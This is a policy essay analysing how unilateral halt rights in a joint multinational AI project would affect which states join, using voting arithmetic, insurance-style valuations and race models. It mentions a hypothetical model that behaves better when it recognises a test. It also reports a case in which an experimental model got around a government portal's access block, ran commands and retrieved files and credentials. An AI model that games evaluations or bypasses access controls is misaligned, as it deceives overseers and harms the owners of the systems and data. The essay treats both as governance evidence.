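# Unilateral halt rights and which states would join a joint AI project

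## What a halt right is and why it affects who joins

A halt right is a member's power to stop the training runs of an AI project that several states own together. A member may hold the power alone or share it with a stated number of others. No state holds a halt right over frontier AI today, because no such project is running. Several proposals would create such a project, and any treaty that did so would need a rule on who can stop the work. That rule also affects which states sign, because a government that fears the technology may refuse to join a project it cannot stop, while one that leads in the technology may refuse to join if its rivals can stop the project.

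### Joint AI projects

A joint AI project is an organisation in which several states fund, oversee and run the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, defines the project similarly but with a more technically demanding goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

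People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but they mean very different things by it. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that some versions would absorb existing AI development while others would run alongside it. This difference matters a great deal for a halt right because, if members keep their own frontier developers, halting the joint run stops only that run.

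Europe has come closest. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, the French presidency announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the plan is for a non-profit laboratory under a consortium of states, with resources worth more than €1 billion in its first phase. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running around the clock. By comparison, Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends hold.

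It is unclear whether EFAI will count as a joint AI project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a lab for frontier models, while Libnanews reports a research agenda of physical-world models, learning methods and simulation. The founders have not yet set up the consortium or the laboratory, and they expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

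AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, and that China presents the organisation as a forum for cooperation and global governance. Unlike a joint AI project, a forum of that kind has no training run to halt.

### Training and deployment

Developers make a model by training it. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, software on thousands of processors feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Developers then deploy the model by selling access to it, installing it in ministries or publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

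A state might want to stop training because waiting to object to deployment could be too late. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a single central facility and a ban on advanced development elsewhere, argues that a system might improve too fast during training for later controls to work. It therefore calls for the means to abort a run at the first signs of dangerous capabilities.

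A project could reasonably make pausing easier than deploying, because engineers can resume a paused run from a saved copy and lose only time and money, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

### Five states and one warning sign

Suppose five states, A to E, share a project whose current training run is expected to last four months. In week six, inspectors from D notice that the half-trained model behaves better whenever it can recognise a test. D wants the run to stop while engineers investigate. E, which has a strong AI industry, thinks the finding is noise. A, B and C are undecided.

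Whether training stops depends on the halt threshold, the number of members (or share of votes) needed to stop it. At a threshold of one, D has a unilateral halt right, and the run stops that evening whatever E thinks. At two, D must win over one undecided state, and at three it must win over two. At five, D also needs E's vote and won't get it.

If D is right about the model, its halt is warranted, meaning that it responds to a real danger. A halt without such a danger is unwarranted. It may be an honest mistake, or it may be a strategic halt, which a state calls to slow a rival or extract a concession. For example, D might refuse to let the run resume until it gets a larger share of the computing time. D's letter could read the same in every case, and E has to decide whether to join before it learns which kind of halt it will face.

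### A veto protects the default

A treaty that gives every member a veto often gives no member a halt right, because any member can veto a decision to halt.

A veto is a power to block a decision, so it protects the default, which is whatever happens when members cannot agree. Suppose the treaty lets training continue unless all five members vote to stop it. If D proposes a stop and E vetoes the proposal, training continues. D's own veto does not help D, because it can only block new restrictions.

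Now suppose that the treaty divides each run into two-month stages and requires all five members to consent before each new stage. At the end of week eight, D withholds its consent and training stops, so the veto is a halt right. Both versions of the treaty may use the word "veto", but they give the power to different parties.

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model unanimity as a rule under which the status quo stands unless everyone agrees to change it. In many organisations, the status quo is the policy already in force. The drafters of a joint AI project can instead choose the status quo by deciding whether a run continues or lapses when the members deadlock.

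A little arithmetic helps in reading a draft. Where *k* of *n* members must agree to stop training, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can keep it going by refusing. Where *m* of *n* must agree to continue, any *n* − *m* + 1 can stop it. For five members:

| Rule in the treaty | Members needed to stop the run | Members needed to keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may stop training | 1 | 5 |
| Three members must agree to stop | 3 | 3 |
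| All members must agree to stop | 5 | 1 |
| Three members must consent to each stage | 3 | 3 |
| All members must consent to each stage | 1 | 5 |

The rules in the first and last rows differ in timing and in how they treat absent members, which the table doesn't show. Renewal votes happen only at the end of a stage, so D would have to wait two more weeks to act. If C's government has just fallen and nobody turns up to vote, training stops under a rule of unanimous renewal, whereas C's absence has no effect under a rule that any member may stop training.

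A halt right may also be unenforceable. Maggi and Morelli start from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign government to follow a vote. If the processors are on E's soil, D's halt right works only if E obeys it or D can physically cut the power. To address this, Forethought's proposal includes kill switches within reach of every founding member. A founding member is a state that helps write the agreement and may hold rights that later members lack.

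### The decision to join

A state joins if membership, with all its rules, is worth more to it than its outside option, which is what it can expect if it does not join. In symbols, state *i* joins when

V*ᵢ*(*k*, *M*) > O*ᵢ*(*M*)

where V is the value of membership, O is the outside option, *k* is the halt threshold and *M* is the set of other states that join. V takes in everything that comes with membership, including access to the models, a share of any profits, the bill, the danger of a run that the state cannot stop and the delay from runs that other members stop. *M* appears on both sides because a state's prospects outside the project depend on who is inside.

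States have very different alternatives to joining. A leading power could refuse and develop frontier AI without the project. A cautious state, which worries more about the dangers of training than about delay, often has no frontier developer of its own, and if it refuses, others may build the technology anyway. Forethought argues that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have comparatively little control over it or share in its benefits, and at worst would risk total disempowerment.

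States can fail to form a joint project even when all of them would prefer a good version of it to a race. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a paper on AI systems with several owners, considers two nations that cannot agree on what policy a jointly owned system should follow. They may then prefer to build separate systems, which leaves each with less time to make its own system safe. Such talks could also break down over a halt rule.

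States can also change one another's outside options. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies to carry out frontier training, with access to advanced AI chips as a key incentive to join. A state that would struggle to buy chips outside the partnership might accept a halt rule it dislikes.

A state should judge a rule by its results across all the occasions when members might use it, including those when the state loses. Maggi and Morelli give an example with two members and a joint action that works only if both take part. Acting leaves a member that favours it 0.5 better off and a member that opposes it 0.2 worse off, so when the two disagree, acting still produces a combined gain of 0.3. If each member is equally likely to favour or oppose the action, independently of the other, a rule of acting whenever at least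 one favours it is worth 0.2 to each on average, compared with 0.125 for a rule that requires both to agree. Both would therefore sign a rule that will sometimes overrule them, provided something stops the overruled member from refusing to take part.

That argument depends on neither member knowing in advance which side it will be on. In an AI project, however, E can guess that it will usually be the one waiting for the run to restart, and D can guess that it will be the one asking for a stop. They therefore can't agree on the best threshold from a shared position of ignorance.

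### Two opposite effects

A halt right that is easy to use can bring cautious states into the project and keep a leading power out. Cautious states value membership more because the other members cannot override their safety concerns. A leading power values it less because a rival inside the project could use the right to stall the work.

These are the effects to expect first, but the division has exceptions. A leading power may want a halt right for its own use, and a cautious state that hopes for medicines or growth from AI also loses when another member halts a run for bad reasons.

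A drafter therefore cannot judge the rule apart from the membership it produces. Suppose that, of the five states, a threshold of one brings in A, B, C and D while E stays out. The project looks very safe on paper because any member can stop any run, but E's own laboratories carry on and no member has any power over them. A threshold of four might bring E in and lose D, which would have needed every state except E to take its side. The remaining project would cover the frontier, but its runs would be harder to halt. Comparing the two thresholds as if all five states joined under both would mean comparing two projects that never form.

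One state's choice can also change another's. If A wanted to join mainly for access to E's technology, E's refusal may lead A to refuse too.

Maggi and Morelli model an organisation's voting rule and size as evolving together. Under some conditions, organisations in their model that require unanimity tend to be smaller than those that use majority rule. The model is a useful precedent for treating voting rules and size as one problem, but it does not show which states would join a joint AI project, because its members start out alike, whereas one of the states considered here could build the technology alone.

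### What a drafter has to go on

No state has yet accepted or refused a place in a joint AI project because of a halt right, so there is no direct evidence of how such a right affects membership. Any argument about its effect has to rely on models, proposals and precedents.

The models mostly address related questions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, has two self-interested states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. This helps in analysing a state's outside option, meaning what it can expect if it doesn't join, but is of little use for analysing voting inside a shared organisation. Proposals show what their designers think states would accept, which is weaker evidence than states actually accepting. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global development project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and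 that if it succeeded it could become powerful relative to any single signatory. A small state might insist on a halt right because of that potential power.

Governments have already chosen voting rules for international organisations that deal with other subjects. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists the main choices, including equal or weighted votes and majority, supermajority or unanimity rules. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the major systems and judged all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They attributed this less to great powers than to the difficulty of designing a voting rule that allows efficient decisions and still protects members' legitimate interests.

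A drafter should first estimate how much cautious states would value a halt right, and then how much a leading power would lose from it. The drafter can use those estimates to choose a threshold and work out which states would join a project of, say, ten members. The next step is to test the result against existing proposals and against organisations that states joined or refused to join. Bargaining over terms that might keep both cautious states and leading powers in the project should come last, once the drafter knows which states would stay out under the halt right alone.

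## Estimate what a halt right is worth to cautious and weaker states

The estimate starts with what each state could do on its own, because a state that badly needs the project may join under almost any halt rule, while one with a good alternative can hold out for better terms.

### What each state could do alone

Of the states that can't build frontier AI alone, the ones that supply the chip industry have the most leverage. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a summary of its proposal, includes four of them among the founding members: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government could threaten to ban exports of those machines. But such a ban would only limit the chips that a leading power can make in later years. Its installed chips would keep running,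 so the ban would not stop a four-month training run.

Other middle powers, such as Canada, France and Australia, have researchers, data and some computers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls such countries "AI bridge powers" and reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI processor), China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them, about 7% of the American total.

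These countries are now pooling their computing power. In autumn 2026 Canada joined EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which European states buy supercomputers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the attraction was "access to a compute power no one can build alone" (BetaKit, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). According to Clubic's *L'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs au Canada*, the network's best machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's best ranks 95th. The EU also wants €30 billion, much of it from private investors, for seven very large AI data centres. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five of these by 2027, but consortia had until 12 November 2026 just to apply.

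A middle power can buy access to American or Chinese models, but the seller can cut off that access. It can use models whose weights are public, but these trail the best closed models by months, and security agencies may one day stop developers from releasing them. Or it can back a national champion. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. They doubt that any bridge power could sustain that spending alone, so they recommend a partnership of bridge powers without the United States or China.

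In a negotiation, a middle power that dislikes the halt rule in an American-led project could threaten to help build that partnership's project instead. The Americans might not take the threat seriously, because the partnership would run on processors that American companies sell. And if Forethought's forecast of $1 trillion for the largest training run is closer to the truth, the bridge powers probably can't afford to train a frontier model even together.

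States with no AI industry can buy the technology or do without it. Forethought's proposal would give non-members in good standing a share of the equity and other benefits, and would cut countries in bad standing out of all AI-related trade. The promised share makes a halt right a weaker inducement to join, because a state that will get some of the profits anyway has less reason to pay for a seat. The rights that come with the seat therefore have to be worth more to attract it.

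### What these states ask for

Governments ask for both limits on frontier AI and access to it, usually in different documents. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the statement, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

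In November 2026 Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway and several other states backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" together with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to shut down their systems when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration is voluntary, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar, said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The declaration suggests that these governments like the idea of a shutdown, but because signing required almost nothing of them, it is poor evidence of what they would give up for the power to order one.

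Plans for joint development give priority to benefits other than a halt right. Abecassis and colleagues list guaranteed and cheap access to the models, less exposure to foreign coercion, licensing income and more influence over global rules. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* asks the EU for €35 billion over three years, with the aim of economic growth, better security and AI that people can trust. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), Canada's ambassador to the UN explains his country's preference for "sovereign capacity", targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues for pooling resources to keep a choice between the United States and China.

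Most of these are researchers' accounts of what states should want. A drafter who assumes that every weaker state is cautious and will give up a lot for a halt right is going beyond the evidence.

### How a halt right could bring a weaker state in

D is the member whose inspectors noticed that a model behaved better when it recognised a test. Before D signs, the founders want its money, its best researchers and, if it makes chip components, a secure supply of them. The request for researchers is a serious one, since Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Under Forethought's terms, D must also ban frontier training outside the project, which ends any programme of its own.

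D can refuse all of this before it signs. A year after signing, it has spent the money and the researchers have moved. Forethought would tie votes to equity, so if D paid for 4% of the project, it would have 4% of the votes, and the larger members could outvote it on whether a run is safe.

D's position gets worse if the project succeeds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might gain such a large advantage that it becomes a de facto world government. Other countries could try to prevent this by threatening to withhold essential chipmaking components or to go to war. Forethought adds that such threats are less likely to work against a consortium, which could include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought counts having the supply chain inside the project as a strength, but by joining, the Dutch government would remove one of the few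 outside checks on the project.

So when D signs, it needs to get a protection that will still work once it has nothing left to withhold. A halt right might provide that, though a 4% vote won't. A halt right also acts much faster than an export ban.

A halt right is also a promise that the other members could break. Once a chip embargo no longer threatens the project, they may be strong enough to ignore D's instruction to stop. The right is therefore worth most in the early years, while they still need D's cooperation. After that, its worth depends on how hard it is for them to disobey.

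### The halt right as insurance

A halt right resembles an insurance policy, in that D gives something up now for protection against an event that will probably never happen. A rough value is

value = *p* × *L* × *q*

where *p* is the chance of a danger that the majority would ignore, *L* is the loss that D would avoid if training stopped in time, and *q* is the chance that D's halt works.

People will tend to overestimate *p* by treating it as the chance that training goes badly wrong. *p* is the chance of a grave danger that the majority fails to recognise. If the majority sees the danger, it will stop the run and D's right adds nothing. Suppose D's government sees a 10% chance of a grave danger over the project's ten-year life, and thinks the majority would recognise it four times in five. Then *p* is 2%. A state that trusts the other members' judgement should put *p* close to zero, even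 if it is very afraid of AI.

*L* covers both accidents and the loss of independence that Forethought worries about. A halt that only postpones the loss doesn't count as avoiding it. If the engineers resume after three months without fixing the fault, D has avoided very little.

*q* is the product of five probabilities, one for each step that has to succeed. D has to see the warning sign, recognise what it means, dare to act on it and have its instruction obeyed, and the same training must not then happen somewhere else. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, *q* is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

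Suppose *L* is $2 trillion, around two years of D's national income. With *p* at 2%, the expected loss is $40 billion, and the right is worth some fraction of that:

| D's situation | *q* | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five steps has a 95% chance | 77% | $31 billion |
| Each has an 80% chance | 33% | $13 billion |
| As above, but D has no evaluators, so recognising the danger has a 10% chance | 4% | $1.6 billion |
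| As above, and the other members can pressure D, so daring to act also has a 10% chance | 0.5% | $0.2 billion |

These inputs are invented, and a real government could easily be wrong about *p* by a factor of ten. But the steps would still multiply in a real case, so one weak step would remove most of the right's value, and strengthening the others would not restore it. A state in the third row would gain far more from hiring evaluators than from arguing over the wording of the right.

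### Whether the halt would work

D can't respond to a test result it hasn't seen. A summary from the project's engineers is a poor substitute for direct access to the logs, because the engineers want to finish the run and know that a worrying report could end it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes or similar bodies could pause development. According to the paper, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such bodies by early 2025. A state without one would have to rely on another member's judgement of the evidence, so its halt right would in practice belong partly to that member.

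Even good evaluators will often be unsure whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test of some dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model can answer hard questions about biology and still be no help to an amateur trying to build a weapon. D's inspectors would therefore usually have suspicions they couldn't prove.

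The weakness of the science is a reason to prefer a unilateral halt right to a vote, because in a vote D would have to persuade other governments with evidence that may not convince anyone. It also makes an honest but unwarranted halt more likely, so the other members will resist granting the right.

D may not dare to use its halt right. Stopping the run would annoy every member that wanted it to continue, and some of them may supply D's weapons, cloud computing or AI. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could degrade or cut off the service another country depends on. Washington has already criticized Australia for barring children under 16 from social media (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), and halting the world's largest training run would be a far bigger provocation.

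If the machines are on E's territory, a vote to halt works only if E obeys it and turns them off. D doesn't have to rely on E if its own staff control a physical switch, much as British officers once held one of the two keys to American missiles based in Britain. The processors can also be built to stop unless D renews an expiring licence, so the other members have to persuade D each time it expires.

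A licence can't stop a training run before the licence expires. A switch controls only the machines it is wired to, so engineers who have copied the half-trained weights to another site can continue there. Neither device protects D from E, which can pressure D to renew a licence just as it can pressure D to change a vote. A cautious state would probably still prefer either device to a vote.

Whether training moves elsewhere after a halt depends on who else is in the project. Under Forethought's proposal, members agree to ban frontier training outside the project, so a halt would stop it in every member state at once, though not in China. In a partnership of bridge powers, a halt would stop one training run while the United States and China, which have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity on October 2025 figures, continued training. A halt right is therefore worth most to a cautious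 state when the leading power is a member, which is also when the right is hardest to get.

### The Medicare portal

A training programme abroad can harm a state with no frontier developer, as happened in Australia in 2026. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, for internal use only and without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the model reached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the data, the model got around the block, ran commands on the server, opened non-public files and wrote files of its own.

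The damage was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay was what angered Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

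- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public.
- The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The first account was also incomplete. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

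Suppose a joint project had been training this model, and Australia was a member with a unilateral halt right. The right would not have prevented the breach, because nobody in Canberra knew about it and the government's own systems had failed to detect it. The right would have been useless for the next 54 days, because the developer hadn't noticed the breach either. It could have made a difference only from 12 August, and only if the treaty obliged the project to tell members at once. In that case, Australia could have stopped training four weeks before it actually learned of the breach.

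It is unclear whether Australia would have halted the run. Halting an enormous training run over aggregate health statistics looks disproportionate, and *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a government keen to attract American AI investment. But a model that works around a refusal while still in training is close to a textbook warning sign. Two sensible governments could disagree about whether to halt, and a unilateral right exists for such cases.

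Much of what Australia lacked was information, and it has since obtained some of that without a halt right. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Those changes are voluntary, and OpenAI promises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents. A halt right could help enforce a disclosure duty, since a member that can stop the training run is hard to put off with an email to a public inbox. But it could also give staff a reason to keep quiet about anything that might lead a member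 to use it.

Australia was not a member of anything. A state that stays out of a joint AI project would likewise be exposed to the project's mistakes with no right to stop it, and should count that as a disadvantage of staying out.

### States that would rather have speed

Some weaker states would prefer a treaty in which nobody has a unilateral halt right. They want the models, the income and the jobs, and they see a halt mostly as a delay. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries that come late to AI risk lasting weakness, and they want the partnership to decide quickly and avoid the lengthy consensus processes that slowed some earlier multinational projects. Canada is putting $1.6 billion into one AI company, Cohere, and presumably wants results.

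States may also be able to get access to powerful models without joining. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too risky to release publicly, to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including the Australian government. Anthropic can presumably withdraw that access at any time, but a government that already has the model may see little reason to pay to join a project that any member can stop.

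Voters may be more cautious about AI than ministers. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A government that wants to move quickly could therefore still need to show the public that it can halt the project.

Even a cautious state has to weigh the insurance its own halt right provides against the losses from other members' halts. Suppose D joins a project with nine other members, each with a unilateral halt right and a 3% chance per year of calling an unwarranted halt. The chance of at least one such halt in any year is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, and D should expect about 2.7 of them over ten years. If the project is worth $20 billion a year to D and each halt deprives it of three months of that value, D should expect to lose $13.5 billion over the decade, slightly more than the $13 billion its own right was worth in the table's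 second row.

D would get some benefit from the other members' halt rights, because their inspectors might catch a danger that D's had missed. The benefit would be larger if the other members' evaluators looked for different things than if all ten members relied on the same two institutes. D would do best if it alone held a halt right, but each of the other nine can reason the same way about itself.

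## Estimate what the same right costs a leading power

Of the five states in the earlier example, only E has its own frontier laboratories. Its outside option is to race, and the value of racing depends on how likely E is to win and how likely the race is to end in disaster.

### When a leading power would join a project with no halt right

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of AI chips that can enforce rules on their own use, model the choice as a game between two major powers. Each can cooperate or race. They set the value of cooperating at 1, which stands for a world where the powers roughly keep their present balance and avoid the major risks from AI. The value of racing depends on three numbers:

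- *W*, the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperating
- *c*, the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI
- *a*, the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state that races can therefore expect

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *a*

and it does better to cooperate when that comes to less than 1. Aarne and Petrie derive the condition for a state that is thinking of leaving an agreement. They apply it to joining as well, where the main difference is that one power may start ahead.

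They use 1.5 for *W*. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10, while one content with what it had would put it near 1. For *c* they use 10%. They start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They go higher because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future. At these values, a state should cooperate if its chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If *W* is 2, the limit drops to 56%, so it depends heavily on how much a government wants to win.

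Even a state that is certain to win should cooperate if catastrophe is likely enough. Setting *a* to 1 gives *W* × (1 − *c*) < 1, which holds when *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this limit as 1/*W*, which is correct only when *W* is 2. When *W* is 1.5, the correct limit is 33% and the printed one is 67%, which is too strict. When *W* is 4, the correct limit is 75% and the printed one is 25%, which is a worse mistake because it is too low. A drafter who used the printed limit for a *W* of 4 and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% would expect every leading power to join, but racing would be worth 2.5 to a power with a 90% chance of winning, compared with 1 for cooperating.

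Aarne and Petrie also say that a power with an 80% chance of winning may still gain by joining, under plausible assumptions. With the values they use, it wouldn't, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and joining is worth 1. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above 17%, or if winning were worth less than 1.39. Officials in the same government could easily disagree by that much.

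### The halt right as a deduction

Aarne and Petrie's model has no halt right in it. The present author has extended it by subtracting an expected loss, *d*, from the value of cooperating. A state then joins when

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *a* < 1 − *d*

where *d* is the share of cooperation's value that the state expects to lose because other members can stop the training. With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10%:

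| E's chance of winning alone | Value of racing | Largest *d* that E will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| 80% | 1.08 | None, because E stays out even without a halt right |

We can estimate *d* roughly from the earlier ten-member project. Each member should expect the others to call about 2.7 unwarranted three-month halts over ten years, for a total of about eight months of lost training. If every month is worth the same, *d* is about 0.07, and E would join only if its chance of winning alone were below 69%.

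Lost time is the easiest part of *d* to estimate and may be the smallest. If the computers for a leading run cost $20.6 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, and last four years, leaving them idle for three months wastes about $1.3 billion. E could lose far more if it has to make concessions to get the run restarted, or if a rival gains ground while it waits.

Warranted halts reduce *d*, since E would also suffer if a run went badly wrong. Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation avoids the major risks, but a project that nobody can stop might not avoid them. If other members' halt rights cut the chance of a catastrophe inside the project by three percentage points, they cancel 0.03 of the loss. The benefit could even exceed the loss, and then E should want the others to hold the right. E's government would believe this only if it expected foreign inspectors to catch something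 that its own inspectors would miss or that it would be tempted to ignore.

The figures in the table are probably too favourable to joining. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing the race is worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing is worth 0.92 to a state with a 60% chance of winning, and the largest *d* it will accept falls from 0.19 to 0.08.

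### When a strategic halt helps a rival

Suppose B, a rival of E inside the project, is six months behind E in AI and halts the joint run on a pretext. If that run was the only frontier training in either country, B has stopped its own progress too. Three months later, B is still six months behind and has paid its share of the cost of the idle machines. Anyone who fears that rivals will "use the right to stall the work" therefore also needs to explain how a rival gains from stalling work it shares.

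B could gain by continuing to train elsewhere. If the treaty lets members keep their own laboratories, B can train there openly, though E can too. If the treaty bans them, B needs a secret site. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case, in which the project's chips need regular approval from every major power. A power that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could withhold approval and disable everyone else's.

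An outsider could also catch up during the halt. This helps B only if B is close to the outsider, but it hurts E whatever B's reasons for halting, so a sincere halt by D would hurt E just as much. E may therefore object to a halt right even when it trusts every member that holds one.

B's third way to gain is to sell its consent. It can do this without a secret laboratory, as long as it can wait longer than E. If each month of waiting costs E $10 billion and B $1 billion, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than another month of waiting. B might ask for money, computing time or E's technical secrets. Aarne and Petrie warn that a power able to block approvals could extract excessive concessions, though they note that some people would welcome such leverage as a way to get fairer shares or more safety. Once E has paid, the other members know that a halt can be profitable,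 so E should raise its estimate of how many halts will occur.

A halt on training also lets other work continue. B could use the time to build chip factories, which would help it if chips were its main weakness. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a three-month halt would do little for China's chips, though a halt of several years might do a lot.

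### How a ban on outside training changes the cost

A treaty can forbid frontier training outside the project, as Forethought proposes. This could make a halt more or less damaging to E, depending on whether the ban binds E's main rival.

| Who has to stop during a halt | What E loses |
|---|---|
| Only the joint run | The project's output for those months, while E's own laboratories keep working |
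| All members, with the rival outside | E's lead, which shrinks at the rival's full speed |
| All members, with the rival inside and able to cheat | E's lead, which shrinks at the speed of the rival's secret training |
| All members, with the rival inside and reliable verification | Time, and whatever E pays for consent to restart |

The second row, where the ban covers only members, is the worst for E. With no ban, E's own laboratories would protect its lead during a halt. The members-only ban removes that protection and leaves the rival free to continue. A project of the United States and its allies would be in this position if China stayed out. Bringing China in would reduce the loss from outsiders but give a rival a vote and possibly a halt right.

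The last row requires verification good enough to deter a secret run. Aarne and Petrie would register chips, chip factories and data centres, station observers in the factories and expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating. They would also test one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, this test would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, assuming that it recognises every bad chip it examines. For 10,000 chips, the chance would be more than 99.99%. A frontier run needs many more than 1,000 chips, so tampering with enough of them would be hard to hide from this test.

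The test does not cover chips the state already owns. A government could report a shipment lost and install the chips in a secret data centre, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". Inspectors would have to account for China's existing stock before E could rely on the ban.

How fast E could respond after catching a cheat also matters. Aarne and Petrie expect that if inspectors detect cheating quickly, the state that breaks the agreement first will have little better than an even chance of winning the race that follows. They suggest that an agreement based on inspections may be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves, because the other side could restart its own training at once instead of first having to disable the restrictions on its machines.

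The halt right makes this requirement stricter. At the values used above, a member without the halt right in its agreement stays as long as its chance of winning by leaving first is below 74%. If the member expects to lose 0.19 to halts, that chance has to be below 60%. If a halt lasts a long time, the member will compare leaving with its current loss, which may be much higher than the average it expected when it signed.

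### Halt lengths and the lead over China

Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months, rather than years, behind American ones. Plausible halts are about as long. Engineers might need a few weeks to investigate one warning sign, and Forethought envisions pauses of a few months. A halt caused by a dispute over concessions would have no natural end.

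The next table shows how much of its lead E would lose. The secret programme's speed, a fifth of normal, is invented.

| Length of halt | Rival outside, training at full speed | Rival inside, training secretly at a fifth of its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Two weeks | Three days |
| Three months | Three months | 18 days |
| One year | One year | Ten weeks |

If the lead is six months, a two-week halt is tolerable even if China is outside the project. A three-month halt would use up half the lead. The eight months of halts that E expected over ten years in the earlier example would use up all of it, unless E rebuilt the lead between halts with its larger stock of chips.

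A rival might also slow down during a halt. The US government accuses Chinese laboratories of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. To the extent that this is true, China's progress depends partly on new American models and would slow without them.

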